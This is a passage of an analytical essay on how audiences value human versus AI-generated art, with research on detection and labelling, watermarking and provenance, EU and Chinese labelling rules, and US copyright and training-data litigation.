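If Hoel is right that people simply consume art as a product, they have little reason to prefer a human song to a generated one that sounds as good, and a large supply of near-copies could make them value both less. His forecast is weaker if people value a song partly because a particular person sang it, since generated songs don't take away that reason. This holds only if listeners can find out which songs came from people.

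### What a work shows about its maker

In an essay in Art Style's *AI and Future Creativity Politics* (2026), the philosopher Jimmy Licon offers two reasons why people might care who made a work. The first is evolutionary. Making art takes time and energy that people could have used to hunt or build shelter, yet every known human population does it. Licon follows Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* that art is partly a costly signal, a display that is useful because it is hard to fake. A male bowerbird builds an elaborate structure that he never lives in, which shows females that he has energy to spare. Similarly, a fine carving shows potential mates and allies that the carver is skilled, patient and clever.

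This would explain why people pay many times the price of a cinema ticket for a back-row seat at a play, where the actors can't redo a scene. It would also explain the unease about AI, since a photorealistic portrait no longer proves that the person who made it can draw. Licon expects people to start looking for skill where it is still hard to fake.

The signalling account explains the appeal of virtuosity better than it explains the appeal of some of the works that move people most. In an anonymous four-line English lyric, about five hundred years old, the speaker asks the western wind when it will blow and wishes to be in bed again with a lover. No reader can marry or hire the unknown poet, and four plain lines are poor evidence of stamina. A defender of the account could say that people respond to signs of talent by instinct, even when the talented person is long dead. Writing four lines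 that last for centuries is also very hard. But readers can feel the poem's longing without thinking about how hard it was to write.

Licon's other reason, which he calls "thickness", fits this case better. On this view, a work's history is part of what the work is. A perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* is a different object because Leonardo didn't paint it, and Licon says that people often prefer the ashes of a destroyed original to a flawless copy. Although nobody knows the details of the lyric's history, it has one, because somebody chose those words. If a scholar proved that a random process had produced them, the words would be the same but there would be no poet. This is close to Chiang's point that an apology gets its value from the person who means it.

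Everything has a history, including a generated picture. Licon answers this difficulty by saying that an AI picture's history lacks a single mind with intentions. He cites Simler and Hanson's report of an experiment in which people liked an artwork less when they heard that several artists had made it. But hardly anyone thinks less of a cathedral because it had several makers, so a single maker can't be essential.

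The two accounts predict different effects from labelling a picture as AI-made. If people mainly want evidence of ability, the label should mostly lower their opinion of the skill behind the picture. If they care about where the work came from, the label should also make the picture mean less to them.

### Whether people can tell

In late 2024 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked his readers which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. On average they got 61% right, when guessing would have given 50%. Those who said that art was their job or greatest passion got 67%. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, which made the test harder than spotting AI pictures in an ordinary social media feed at the time. Generators have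 improved since, so people might do worse today.

AI-generated work is no easier to identify in other media. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing whether images, recordings and texts came from people or machines.

Even a model that is now obsolete could write poems that readers mistook for human work. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment with five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and five by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. The 230 readers who weren't told who wrote the poems identified them correctly as AI or human 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They took 61% of the AI poems for human work, compared with 55% of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher, at 5.3 out of 7 against 4.2. Some of that gap may be because Chaucer is hard for modern readers.

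*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) reports similarly close results for paintings, with average ratings of 3.3 out of 5 for AI paintings and 3.2 for human ones. But it used only four paintings. The AI painting was rated clearly higher in one pair and the human painting was rated higher in the other, so different paintings could easily have produced a different average.

### Crediting a person with the picture you love

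Alexander also asked people to name their favourite picture. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The gap was still 22 percentage points after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human each picture looked to people in general and how readily each person answered "human". It was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so it can't have come from people recognising famous paintings.

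Even people who disliked AI art did this.

| Opinion of AI art (1 = most negative) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose an AI-made favourite** | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| **Of those, thought a person had made it** | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| **Chose an AI-made favourite and thought a person had made it** | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

More than a third of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a human had made it. This group was the most accurate of the five overall, so the mistake wasn't due to carelessness.

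The link between liking a work and believing a person made it has several possible explanations. Believing that a person made a picture may make it more enjoyable, or people may reason that anything so moving must have come from a person. They may also want their answers to be consistent. In Alexander's test, participants chose a favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have picked from those they had already decided were human. Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were still about 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point out of 7 they gave it. Chen and colleagues accept that their data can't settle which explanation is right.

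The result is evidence both for and against Hoel's forecast. Participants tended to link their favourites to human makers, which people who only wanted the product would have no obvious reason to do. But they were often wrong, so caring about the maker did little to direct their admiration towards human artists. The participants were also readers of one blog who had chosen to take part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most people.

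### Changing only the label

Researchers test whether beliefs about who made a work affect enjoyment by showing people the same work with different labels. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed Americans a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. They told some that AI had made it and others that it was by Mika J. Baker, a fictional human artist. Appreciation averaged 4.3 out of 7 with the AI label and 4.9 with Baker's name.

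The gap was 0.47 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 68% of the people who believed Baker made the picture liked it more than the average person who was told AI made it.

Alwin de Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* combines many experiments of this kind. It covers 191 effects from studies published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. AI labels slightly reduced people's emotional responses, slightly changed how they saw basic features such as colour, and had a moderate effect on how much meaning they found in the work. The results varied a lot between studies, and with participants' age and the style of the art. De Rooij concludes that the bias probably isn't a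 permanent feature of how people look at art.

Labels also affect how people judge writing. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions of them by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. People favoured passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, a fairly small effect by the usual standards. Thirteen AI models doing the same task favoured the human label by 34.3 points, so a chatbot would be a poor neutral judge. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 further experiments in which people consistently marked down creative writing with an AI label.

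Readers rated the poems in Porter and Machery's study 0.8 points higher out of 7 when told that named poets had written them. This gain is hard to compare with the other results because some of it may have come from the poets' fame.

The experiments give some support to both of Licon's accounts. In Horton, White and Iyengar's *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), people rated 28 pictures with randomly assigned labels. The AI label most reduced how expensive and how skilful they thought a picture was, as the signalling account predicts. De Rooij's larger effect on meaning fits the thickness account better. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, people who thought AI had made a work felt less awe and, as a result, less empathy, which also suggests that audiences respond to more than skill.

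The "certified human" sticker that Hoel had doubts about did matter to participants in these experiments, at least in their questionnaire answers.

### What people say and what they choose

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of people said they would pay more for human-made work than for AI work, but they didn't have to spend any money. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether people would act on such a preference by asking them to give up real money and time.

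In one experiment, 654 Americans read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half were led to believe that Brown had written it, and half were told that ChatGPT had. The story stopped just as a professor began to answer a student's email about using AI. To read the ending, people could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing out text. A random draw then set the amount required. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and got the ending, so people had no reason to offer more or less than the ending was worth to them.

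| | Gap between the AI and human labels | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating of the story** | 0.28 standard deviations | Yes |
| **Money offered for the ending** | 0.2 cents (1.1%) | No |
| **Work offered for the ending** | 0.04 minutes (1.7%) | No |
| **Time spent reading** | about 2% | No |

Afterwards, 37% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing. Yet within that group, people who thought they were reading Brown had offered no more than those who thought they were reading ChatGPT.

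This result is striking, but it comes from one story and very small sums. People made their offers halfway through, when they may have just wanted to know what happened next. A story about a professor's struggle with AI might even be more interesting if AI wrote it. The experiment also can't show whether people would have picked up the story on their own or bought it as a present. Those who thought the story was AI-written were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember a detail from it, which suggests the label affected how they read.

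A broader meta-analysis, reported in *Descriptive Statistics*, covers 72 articles on how consumers respond to AI labels, mostly outside the arts. The average effect was *d* = −0.21. It was −0.16 in studies with real incentives, which could be due to chance, and −0.22 in studies without them. The difference between those two figures could also be due to chance, so the results do not show that the bias disappears when people have something to lose.

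Market evidence has a different problem, because the AI and human works differ in more than their labels. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, buyers tended to choose AI images over human ones, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. But a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball for a leaflet has little reason to care who made it.

*Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan registered in June for a larger auction experiment, gives each bidder £12 and offers them either art prints or mugs printed with haikus. Some bidders learn that AI made everything on sale, and others that people did. The researchers planned to choose works whose origin people couldn't guess, and to match the AI and human works on how much people would pay without knowing the source. Any large gap in the bids should then come mostly from the label. Prints are also a better test of whether people care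 who made a work than the last few paragraphs of a story, because buyers may hang them where visitors ask about them.

### What listeners think is in their playlists

In November 2026 the streaming service Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the polling company Ipsos. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 80% wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music. Just over half (54%) thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, though 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Among the 6,672 who used streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully generated music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out. Many people apparently want to know whether AI made a song without necessarily wanting to avoid it.

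Attitudes differed a lot between countries. In Brazil, 61% saw AI as a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37% in the United States, where the figure had dropped by 17 percentage points in a year.

Deezer gave most prominence to its finding that 74% of streaming users didn't think they had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do". The 74% comes from the survey, but the 57% comes from Deezer's records of a different group, more than 53,000 people who joined in October from other services. People who bring their playlists with them when they switch services may be keener listeners than most, with bigger collections, and a single AI track was enough to include someone in the 57%.

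If the 57% did apply to the people in the survey, at least 31% of them would have had AI music without realising it, because the two figures add up to 131%. That would still be a lot of people, but far fewer than the headline suggests. It also wouldn't show that they listened to AI music often, and such songs get only 1–3% of plays on Deezer.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers because it sells detection software and advertises itself as the first service to label AI music. Ipsos's involvement makes it unlikely that the percentages are badly wrong, but Deezer still has an interest in which ones appear in the headline.

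Micalizzi's *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* (2026) found similar mixed feelings using other methods: interviews, an experiment with sounds and images, and a survey of a representative sample of Italians. People often found AI works technically good and aesthetically convincing, but rarely accepted them as fully creative or as having an author. They associated creativity with intention, emotion and lived experience. Micalizzi also found that ethical worries tended to fade into everyday use rather than lead people to reject the tools. That fits Abel and Johnson's readers, who gave the story lower ratings when they thought AI had written it but offered about as much to finish reading it.

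### Whether imitations lower the value of originals

None of this directly tests Hoel's main prediction, that seeing many imitations makes people value the originals less. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. The closest work suggests that AI pictures can make human ones look better.

In three of their experiments, Horton and colleagues showed people two paintings, one after the other. When the second was presented as human-made, people rated it more highly if the first had been labelled as AI-made rather than human-made. The effect appeared in all three experiments, which had 405, 789 and 709 participants. The last group was chosen to represent the US population and saw a wider range of pictures.

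Malecki and colleagues tested whether seeing a picture with an AI label makes people less supportive of art as a career. On a scale of 1 to 7, support averaged 5.6 among people who had seen such a picture and 5.5 among people who had seen no picture, which is no real difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that any contact with AI art makes people value human art less. They are much weaker evidence against Hoel, who was worried about hundreds of imitations of something people already love rather than one labelled picture by an unknown maker. The label itself may have produced the contrast, because it tells people which painting to admire for its human effort.

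A proper test would send fans of one illustrator pictures every day for a month. Some fans would get labelled AI imitations of the illustrator's work, some the same imitations without labels, and the rest unrelated AI pictures. If Hoel is right that repetition causes the damage, both groups who saw imitations should care less about the originals by the end of the month, and still care less some weeks later. If knowing who made a work protects it, the fans who saw labels should be less affected.

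One result from Horton and colleagues suggests that doubt could do harm even without repetition. They told some people that a set of pictures included both human and AI work, but not which was which. These people rated the pictures as less skilful than did people who saw the same set with no mention of AI, although they were just as willing to call them art. Horton and colleagues think the viewers were marking down the pictures they suspected were AI-made. Such suspicions are often wrong. In Alexander's test, people mistook human-made pictures for AI work 37% of the time, so an illustrator who draws by hand can lose credit for that work.

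## Labels, credit and payment for the people behind a work

Lingeswaran could tell visitors that ChatGPT generated the picture of his cat. He could also put his own name to it, since he chose the cat, the photograph and the style. OpenAI could credit or pay the artists whose pictures it used to train its model. These are all forms of attribution, but each can happen without the others. For example, a company could license every picture it trains on and still fill a website with unlabelled images, or it could label its images carefully without paying the artists.

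Disclosing the use of AI matters most for Hoel's forecast. Labels change how people respond to a work, so many people seem to care who made it, but they can't act on that if nobody tells them. Credit for the person who directed the AI matters for Altman's forecast, because newcomers who can't own what they make will find it harder to earn money from it. Payment for training material matters for the argument about ownership, because it could return some of the AI companies' income to the artists whose paid work is disappearing.

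### Declarations, detectors and hidden marks

The easiest way to find out whether someone used AI is to ask. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but doesn't pass the answers on to readers. Authors have little reason to volunteer the information. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45% were using AI to assist with their work, and more than three quarters of the rest thought it unethical. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found no disclosure of AI use in any of the novels they studied.

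Labels can mislead readers when only some people disclose their use of AI. Suppose half of 10,000 works are AI-generated and 40% of those are labelled. Of the 8,000 works without a label, 3,000 are AI-generated, so a reader who assumes that unlabelled works are human-made will be wrong about more than a third of them.

Detection programs, which don't rely on people to label their work honestly, learn the statistical differences between examples of human and AI work, so they tend to do badly on anything unlike those examples. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that detectors trained on one image model's pictures can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on a newer model's. Commercial detectors scored 91% on fully generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly changed.

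A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in its output. In one design for text, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the program slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the rule will pick favoured words about half the time, so 140 favoured words in a 200-word passage are very unlikely to be due to luck. In a 20-word passage, a human writer would reach the same proportion, 14 words, by luck about 6% of the time.

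Short texts are therefore hard to watermark, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice exempts those under about 150 words, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Longer texts lose the pattern if someone rewords them thoroughly. Strong compression or redrawing by another model can destroy an image's watermark. People who run a downloaded model may be able to switch off its watermark.

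Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file. It lists which program or camera produced the file and what happened to it afterwards. The program or camera signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check that nobody has altered it. OpenAI and Google are among the companies that have adopted a shared standard for these records, called C2PA. The records are hard to forge but easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing record doesn't show how a file was made. A valid record could help an illustrator show that she drew a picture by hand, though a cheat could get one for a generated image by photographing it with a camera that signs its files.

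Because each method fails in a different way, the EU's code asks companies to combine at least two for most kinds of output. Companies that sign the code must also offer a way, usually free, to check whether their own system generated something.

### When half the flags are wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a site receives 10,000 works, of which AI made 100. Its detector catches 95% of the AI works and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It will flag 95 AI works and 99 of the 9,900 human works. Just over half of the flagged works are therefore human-made, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the works correctly.

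The result depends heavily on how common AI work is.

| AI works among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| **1,000** | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| **5,000** | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

A flag from this detector would be fairly trustworthy on Deezer, where AI makes about half of the new songs, but nearly worthless on a small site for hand-drawn illustration. On any site, an honest artist has a 1% risk of a false flag per work. If the errors were independent, someone who uploaded 100 pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster, so artists with certain styles get flagged repeatedly and others never do.

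Even small error rates affect many people on a large platform. The Chinese social network Rednote receives over nine million posts a day. If people made nearly all of them, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-made posts would mislabel about 90,000 a day. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that digital artists there so often struggle with "may contain AI" notices on their work that some livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise.

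A detector's false positives matter more when somebody acts on them. In 2026 the publisher Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after outside analysts concluded that AI had written most of it. A detector's result can be a good reason to ask an author for drafts and notes, but a poor one to cancel a contract without asking.

### What Amazon and Deezer do with the answer

Deezer has gone much further than Amazon. Wendel reports that it has tagged fully generated music since June 2025 and that by August 2026 it had kept more than 42 million such tracks out of its recommendations. He also announced a setting, due before the end of 2026, that lets users remove AI tracks and the artists behind them from their search results.

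Mistakes under these policies can do musicians more harm. Readers never see a wrong answer on Amazon's form, but a musician whom Deezer wrongly flags loses recommendations, and soon some listeners won't find the song in search either. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 songs a day that it doesn't class as AI. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of human songs, it would mislabel about 900 a day, and even at 0.01% it would mislabel nine. Deezer reduces the risk by acting only on fully generated songs, which are easier to recognise than a human song with an AI drum track.

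Amazon could publish the AI-use declarations it already collects, but authors would then have more reason to lie on the form. It could discourage lying by also running an AI detector and asking authors to explain any mismatch. Readers currently can't see the declarations, so those who want to support human novelists have to guess which books to buy.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People who use AI professionally must label deepfakes, meaning images, sound or video that someone could mistake for the real thing. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed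 it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The law's purpose is to prevent deception, so it leaves out much of what worries Hoel. Personal use is exempt, so Lingeswaran can hang up his cat picture without a label. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts that need no label. It treats AI music resembling an existing artist's style as a creative deepfake, which needs only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work. It doesn't count a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as a deepfake.

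The duty to mark AI output covers more works than the duty to tell people about it. An AI-written fantasy novel can be sold without telling readers that AI wrote it, but the company whose program generated the text should still have put a machine-readable mark in it. If the mark survives editing, a bookseller could check for it and label the book voluntarily.

China's rules, in force since September 2025 and translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), cover more. Providers of AI generators must put a hidden label in every file's metadata, and a visible one on work that might confuse the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers that a work is AI-generated if they find it, that it may be AI-generated if only the uploader says so, or that it is suspected to be AI-generated if they find other traces. Users must declare AI work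 when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

China is also stricter about some fiction. The EU accepts a discreet notice on a film that uses AI to make an actor look younger. Since 1 September 2026, China has required a prominent notice in every episode of AI-made micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes), according to *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

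In practice, the labels are easy to avoid. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes how Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video service, gives free users files with a visible watermark and paying users files without one. The rules let a provider omit the watermark if it keeps records and leaves the hidden label in place, but many ordinary edits destroy that label. Unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on Rednote and WeChat in June 2026.

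Sources also disagree about whether platforms must actively detect AI work. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* says they must, while a Chinese regulator quoted in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* said detection isn't mandatory. The wording of the rules fits the regulator's account better, since the rules require platforms to check for hidden labels but only set out what platforms must do if they notice other signs.

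The Chinese government punishes people who misuse AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a campaign removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and violent or vulgar material, so these totals don't show how well labelling works.

### Beginners and mixed work

Labels may discourage the newcomers Altman hopes for. People rate the same work lower when they think AI made it, and that harms a salesman with his first book more than a famous novelist. Beginners can avoid the lower ratings by keeping quiet about their use of AI, which puts those who admit it at a disadvantage. A label may also invite the questions about illness that FACELESS argues artists should be spared.

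This is a good argument against crude labels, but withholding information about AI use also hurts beginners. When audiences know that some works come from AI but not which ones, they suspect human-made works too, and a beginner with no reputation can do little to reassure them. A notice such as "lyrics and singing by the artist, backing music by AI" would give a newcomer credit for what she did without requiring her to explain why she needed help.

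Books that mix human and AI writing also make it hard to decide where a label should begin. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 17.1% of the novels they studied contained some AI text, but no more than 25%. The cutoff made little difference to their results about the market, but if it were used for labelling, it would matter a great deal to an author whose book had 26% AI text. Amazon instead bases its disclosure rule on how the text was produced. A novelist who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft has to declare the use of AI, while one who has AI polish her own draft does not, even if the finished books contain equally little AI wording.

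The EU has official icons for fully generated and for AI-modified content, which is better than a single yes-or-no label. Even so, "AI-modified" could mean a new background or a new face. Most professional work is therefore hard to label precisely, but work at the extremes is not, such as a song that a generator made from one sentence.

### Whether the person who prompts is an author

The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expression. In 2025 it said that this can happen when someone's own work remains visible in the result, or when someone creatively arranges or modifies the output, but that "the mere provision of prompts" is not enough. It reasons that a prompt conveys an idea, which copyright has never protected, and that the program determines how the idea is expressed. The Office therefore treats people who prompt much like patrons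 who tell a painter what they want.

Two cases show what the US Copyright Office will protect in images made with AI. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register the picture unless he disclaimed the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected regions of an image and had AI fill them in again. The registration protects only his selection and arrangement of the AI-generated parts.

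Court rulings since then have left open the hardest question, which is how much human direction a work needs to qualify for copyright. In March 2025 a US federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The judges didn't have to decide how much direction is enough, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author. Courts elsewhere may be more generous. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture because the man who made it had chosen and adjusted his prompts and settings.

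If a prompt were enough for copyright, a company could generate millions of pictures, own them all and threaten artists whose later work looked similar. That risk makes the Office's position easier to defend, even though it seems hard on Allen, who must have made hundreds of decisions. Protecting arrangement and revision rewards people for the part they control.

Lack of copyright limits what newcomers can earn. Someone can sell a generated novel without holding a copyright in it, but they may be unable to stop a rival from selling the same text for less. This hardly matters to a person making a song for their sister, but it matters more to Altman's "idea guy", because copyright won't protect the idea and may not protect what the AI made from it.

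Credit doesn't have to depend on ownership. Film credits name hundreds of people who own no part of the film, and a gallery can name the person who directed an AI image whatever the Copyright Office decides.

### Tracing a picture back to its sources

Paying the artists behind a particular output is difficult because the model doesn't record which works it used. Each training picture slightly changes a huge set of shared numbers, and all of those numbers may contribute to every new picture.

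One way to trace the works behind an output is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool for language models whose training data is public, finds passages of an output that appear word for word in that data. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly searched Google's book collection for rare phrases. A long match is evidence of copying, but not proof, and the method misses influence that leaves no shared words, such as a borrowed plot or a way of drawing clouds.

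A more direct test is to retrain the model without one artist's work and see what changes. This is very expensive for a large model, and it can give absurd results. Suppose ten illustrators draw in the same style and a model could learn it from any one of them. Removing one illustrator's work changes nothing, so the test gives each of them no credit, even though the model would lose the style if all ten illustrators' work were removed.

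The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. Each artist's credit is the average difference she makes when the artists join the training data one at a time, in every possible order. Here only the first to join makes a difference, and each illustrator is first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the credit. But an exact calculation requires knowing how the model would turn out with every possible combination of artists. Ten artists have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have more than a million trillion trillion.

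Researchers estimate how much individual training examples affected an output. Influence functions, for instance, approximate how the output would change if an example had counted slightly more or less in training, without retraining the model. They can suggest which examples mattered, but are too rough to settle what one illustrator should receive for one picture. Outsiders usually can't run them on commercial models, because the calculation requires both the model's parameters and its training data.

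### Paying for access instead of influence

Licences charge for the use of a work in training, so nobody has to measure how much the work affected the model. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence, half of what an AI company would pay. Authors could refuse, and everyone who accepted got the same fee however much the model learned from their book.

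Settlements have worked in a similar way. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, as compensation for how it had obtained them. A company that bought and scanned a copy of each book could rely on the same ruling to train on them without paying their authors anything more.

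Rights holders want AI developers to have to pay for the works they train on. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist, so unlicensed training deprives owners of fees. This argument is partly circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. But if developers are already buying licenses, that does undercut any claim that licensing is impossible.

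### Market dilution in court

In the United States, whether developers must pay depends mostly on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models, made the market effect central to the dispute about AI.

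Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, which meant that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. But he also set out an argument that could defeat a developer in another case:

1. A company copies books to train a model.
2. People use the model to produce large numbers of competing books, none of which copies the originals' text.
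3. The new books take sales from the old ones.
4. Authors then have less reason to write, which is the harm copyright exists to prevent.
5. The original copying therefore damaged the market and should weigh against fair use.

Opponents mostly dispute the last step. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) quotes her own organisation, Authors Alliance, which calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*, Quinn has no right to keep those romances off the market. Alsup took a similar view in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing works.

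The comparison with schoolchildren neglects scale, since no class of children publishes a novel every 45 minutes. But copyright has never limited how many rivals an author can face. A court that counts lawful competition as harm will have to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a writing course that used copied novels to train a generation of successful novelists.

The authors also have difficulty showing that the use of their own books caused the harm. Sales figures may now supply the evidence that Chhabria found missing, at least for genre fiction, but they show the effect of AI books in general. Meta could reply that Llama would have produced much the same romances without these thirteen authors' books, just as removing any one of the ten illustrators changes nothing. Chhabria's theory is more convincing when all of a genre's authors sue together than when only a few do.

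It also fits unknown writers better than famous ones. Chhabria thought AI books would probably do little to Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* include Ta-Nehisi Coates, whose readers want a book by him in particular. An unknown writer who would be harmed more may not yet have written anything they could sue over.

In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports. They pointed out that judges had already disagreed on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

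Attention has since moved to New York, where news publishers and authors including George R. R. Martin are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have argued over whether Judge Sidney Stein should decide the fair-use question without a trial. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, with 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. Kang thinks 56 briefs is probably a record for a copyright case at this level.

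### Who would get the money

Payment could strengthen the companies that McAvan and Grba already distrust. If developers divided a $100 million fund equally among the roughly six billion images in LAION-5B, the payment would be about 1.7 cents per image. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the dataset would get $17, while a company that owned half a billion would get more than $8 million.

The *Bartz* settlement favoured established authors in another way, since it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Traditional publishers usually register books, but self-published authors often don't. Self-published authors were therefore among the least likely to be paid, although they were the most exposed to competition from cheap AI novels.

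Licence fees might also protect the largest AI developers from competition, because OpenAI can afford to license a newspaper's archive but a group of hobbyists training a free model probably can't. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues in the New York case that the unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. Both concerns are reasonable, because free copying favours AI companies over publishers, but high licence fees make it harder for poorer AI companies to compete with richer ones.

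Payment is still possible, because a fund doesn't have to pay by the image. If a million artists shared the same $100 million equally, each would get $100, and a stock-image company would get nothing for having a large catalogue. The organisers would still have to decide who counts as an artist and how to keep out people who uploaded AI pictures to claim a share.

Even a fair scheme might do little for the people McAvan has in mind. An illustrator who used to earn $10,000 a year from routine commissions needs that income every year while she learns to do better work. A single payment of $3,000, the amount per book in the *Bartz* settlement, would replace less than four months of it.

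## What people learn when they create with AI

An illustrator who loses her routine commissions loses practice as well as income. Newcomers, by contrast, get finished work from AI before they have practised at all. Suppose a woman asks a song generator for a sad song about her grandmother. She will get a competent song that could be about anyone's grandmother. To make it about hers, she has to notice what is wrong with it, know what she wants instead, and produce that with the program or a guitar. If she learns to do this, she may go on making songs for years. Otherwise, her songs will stay generic and she will have little reason to make more.

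Teaching therefore matters to both Altman's and Lessig's hopeful forecasts. The people with ideas in Altman's forecast need judgement to tell whether the AI has carried an idea out, and Lessig's hope that makers become better listeners depends on their learning something by making. *Beyond prompt engineering*, a paper about students who compose with AI, calls the danger "cognitive substitution", where the program does the thinking the student was supposed to learn to do.

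Researchers have measured both how good people's work is while they have AI and how well they do later without it. Only the second measure shows whether they learned anything, but most studies of actual courses use the first.

### Why illustrators stopped sooner

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with 150 minutes for each. They let 168 of the artists use an image generator for the second picture, while the other 51 made both without AI. Prizes of up to 10,000 yuan gave everyone a reason to do well. The artists recorded themselves working, and experts who didn't know which pictures involved AI scored snapshots from every 15 minutes of work out of 100.

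Artists who used AI averaged 53 points within 15 minutes, a score that had taken them an hour to reach without it. Their progress then slowed, and after an hour with AI, another 15 minutes brought no measurable improvement, whereas unaided pictures kept improving for about two hours. Among people who worked for the full 150 minutes, the AI-assisted pictures were not significantly better than the unaided ones.

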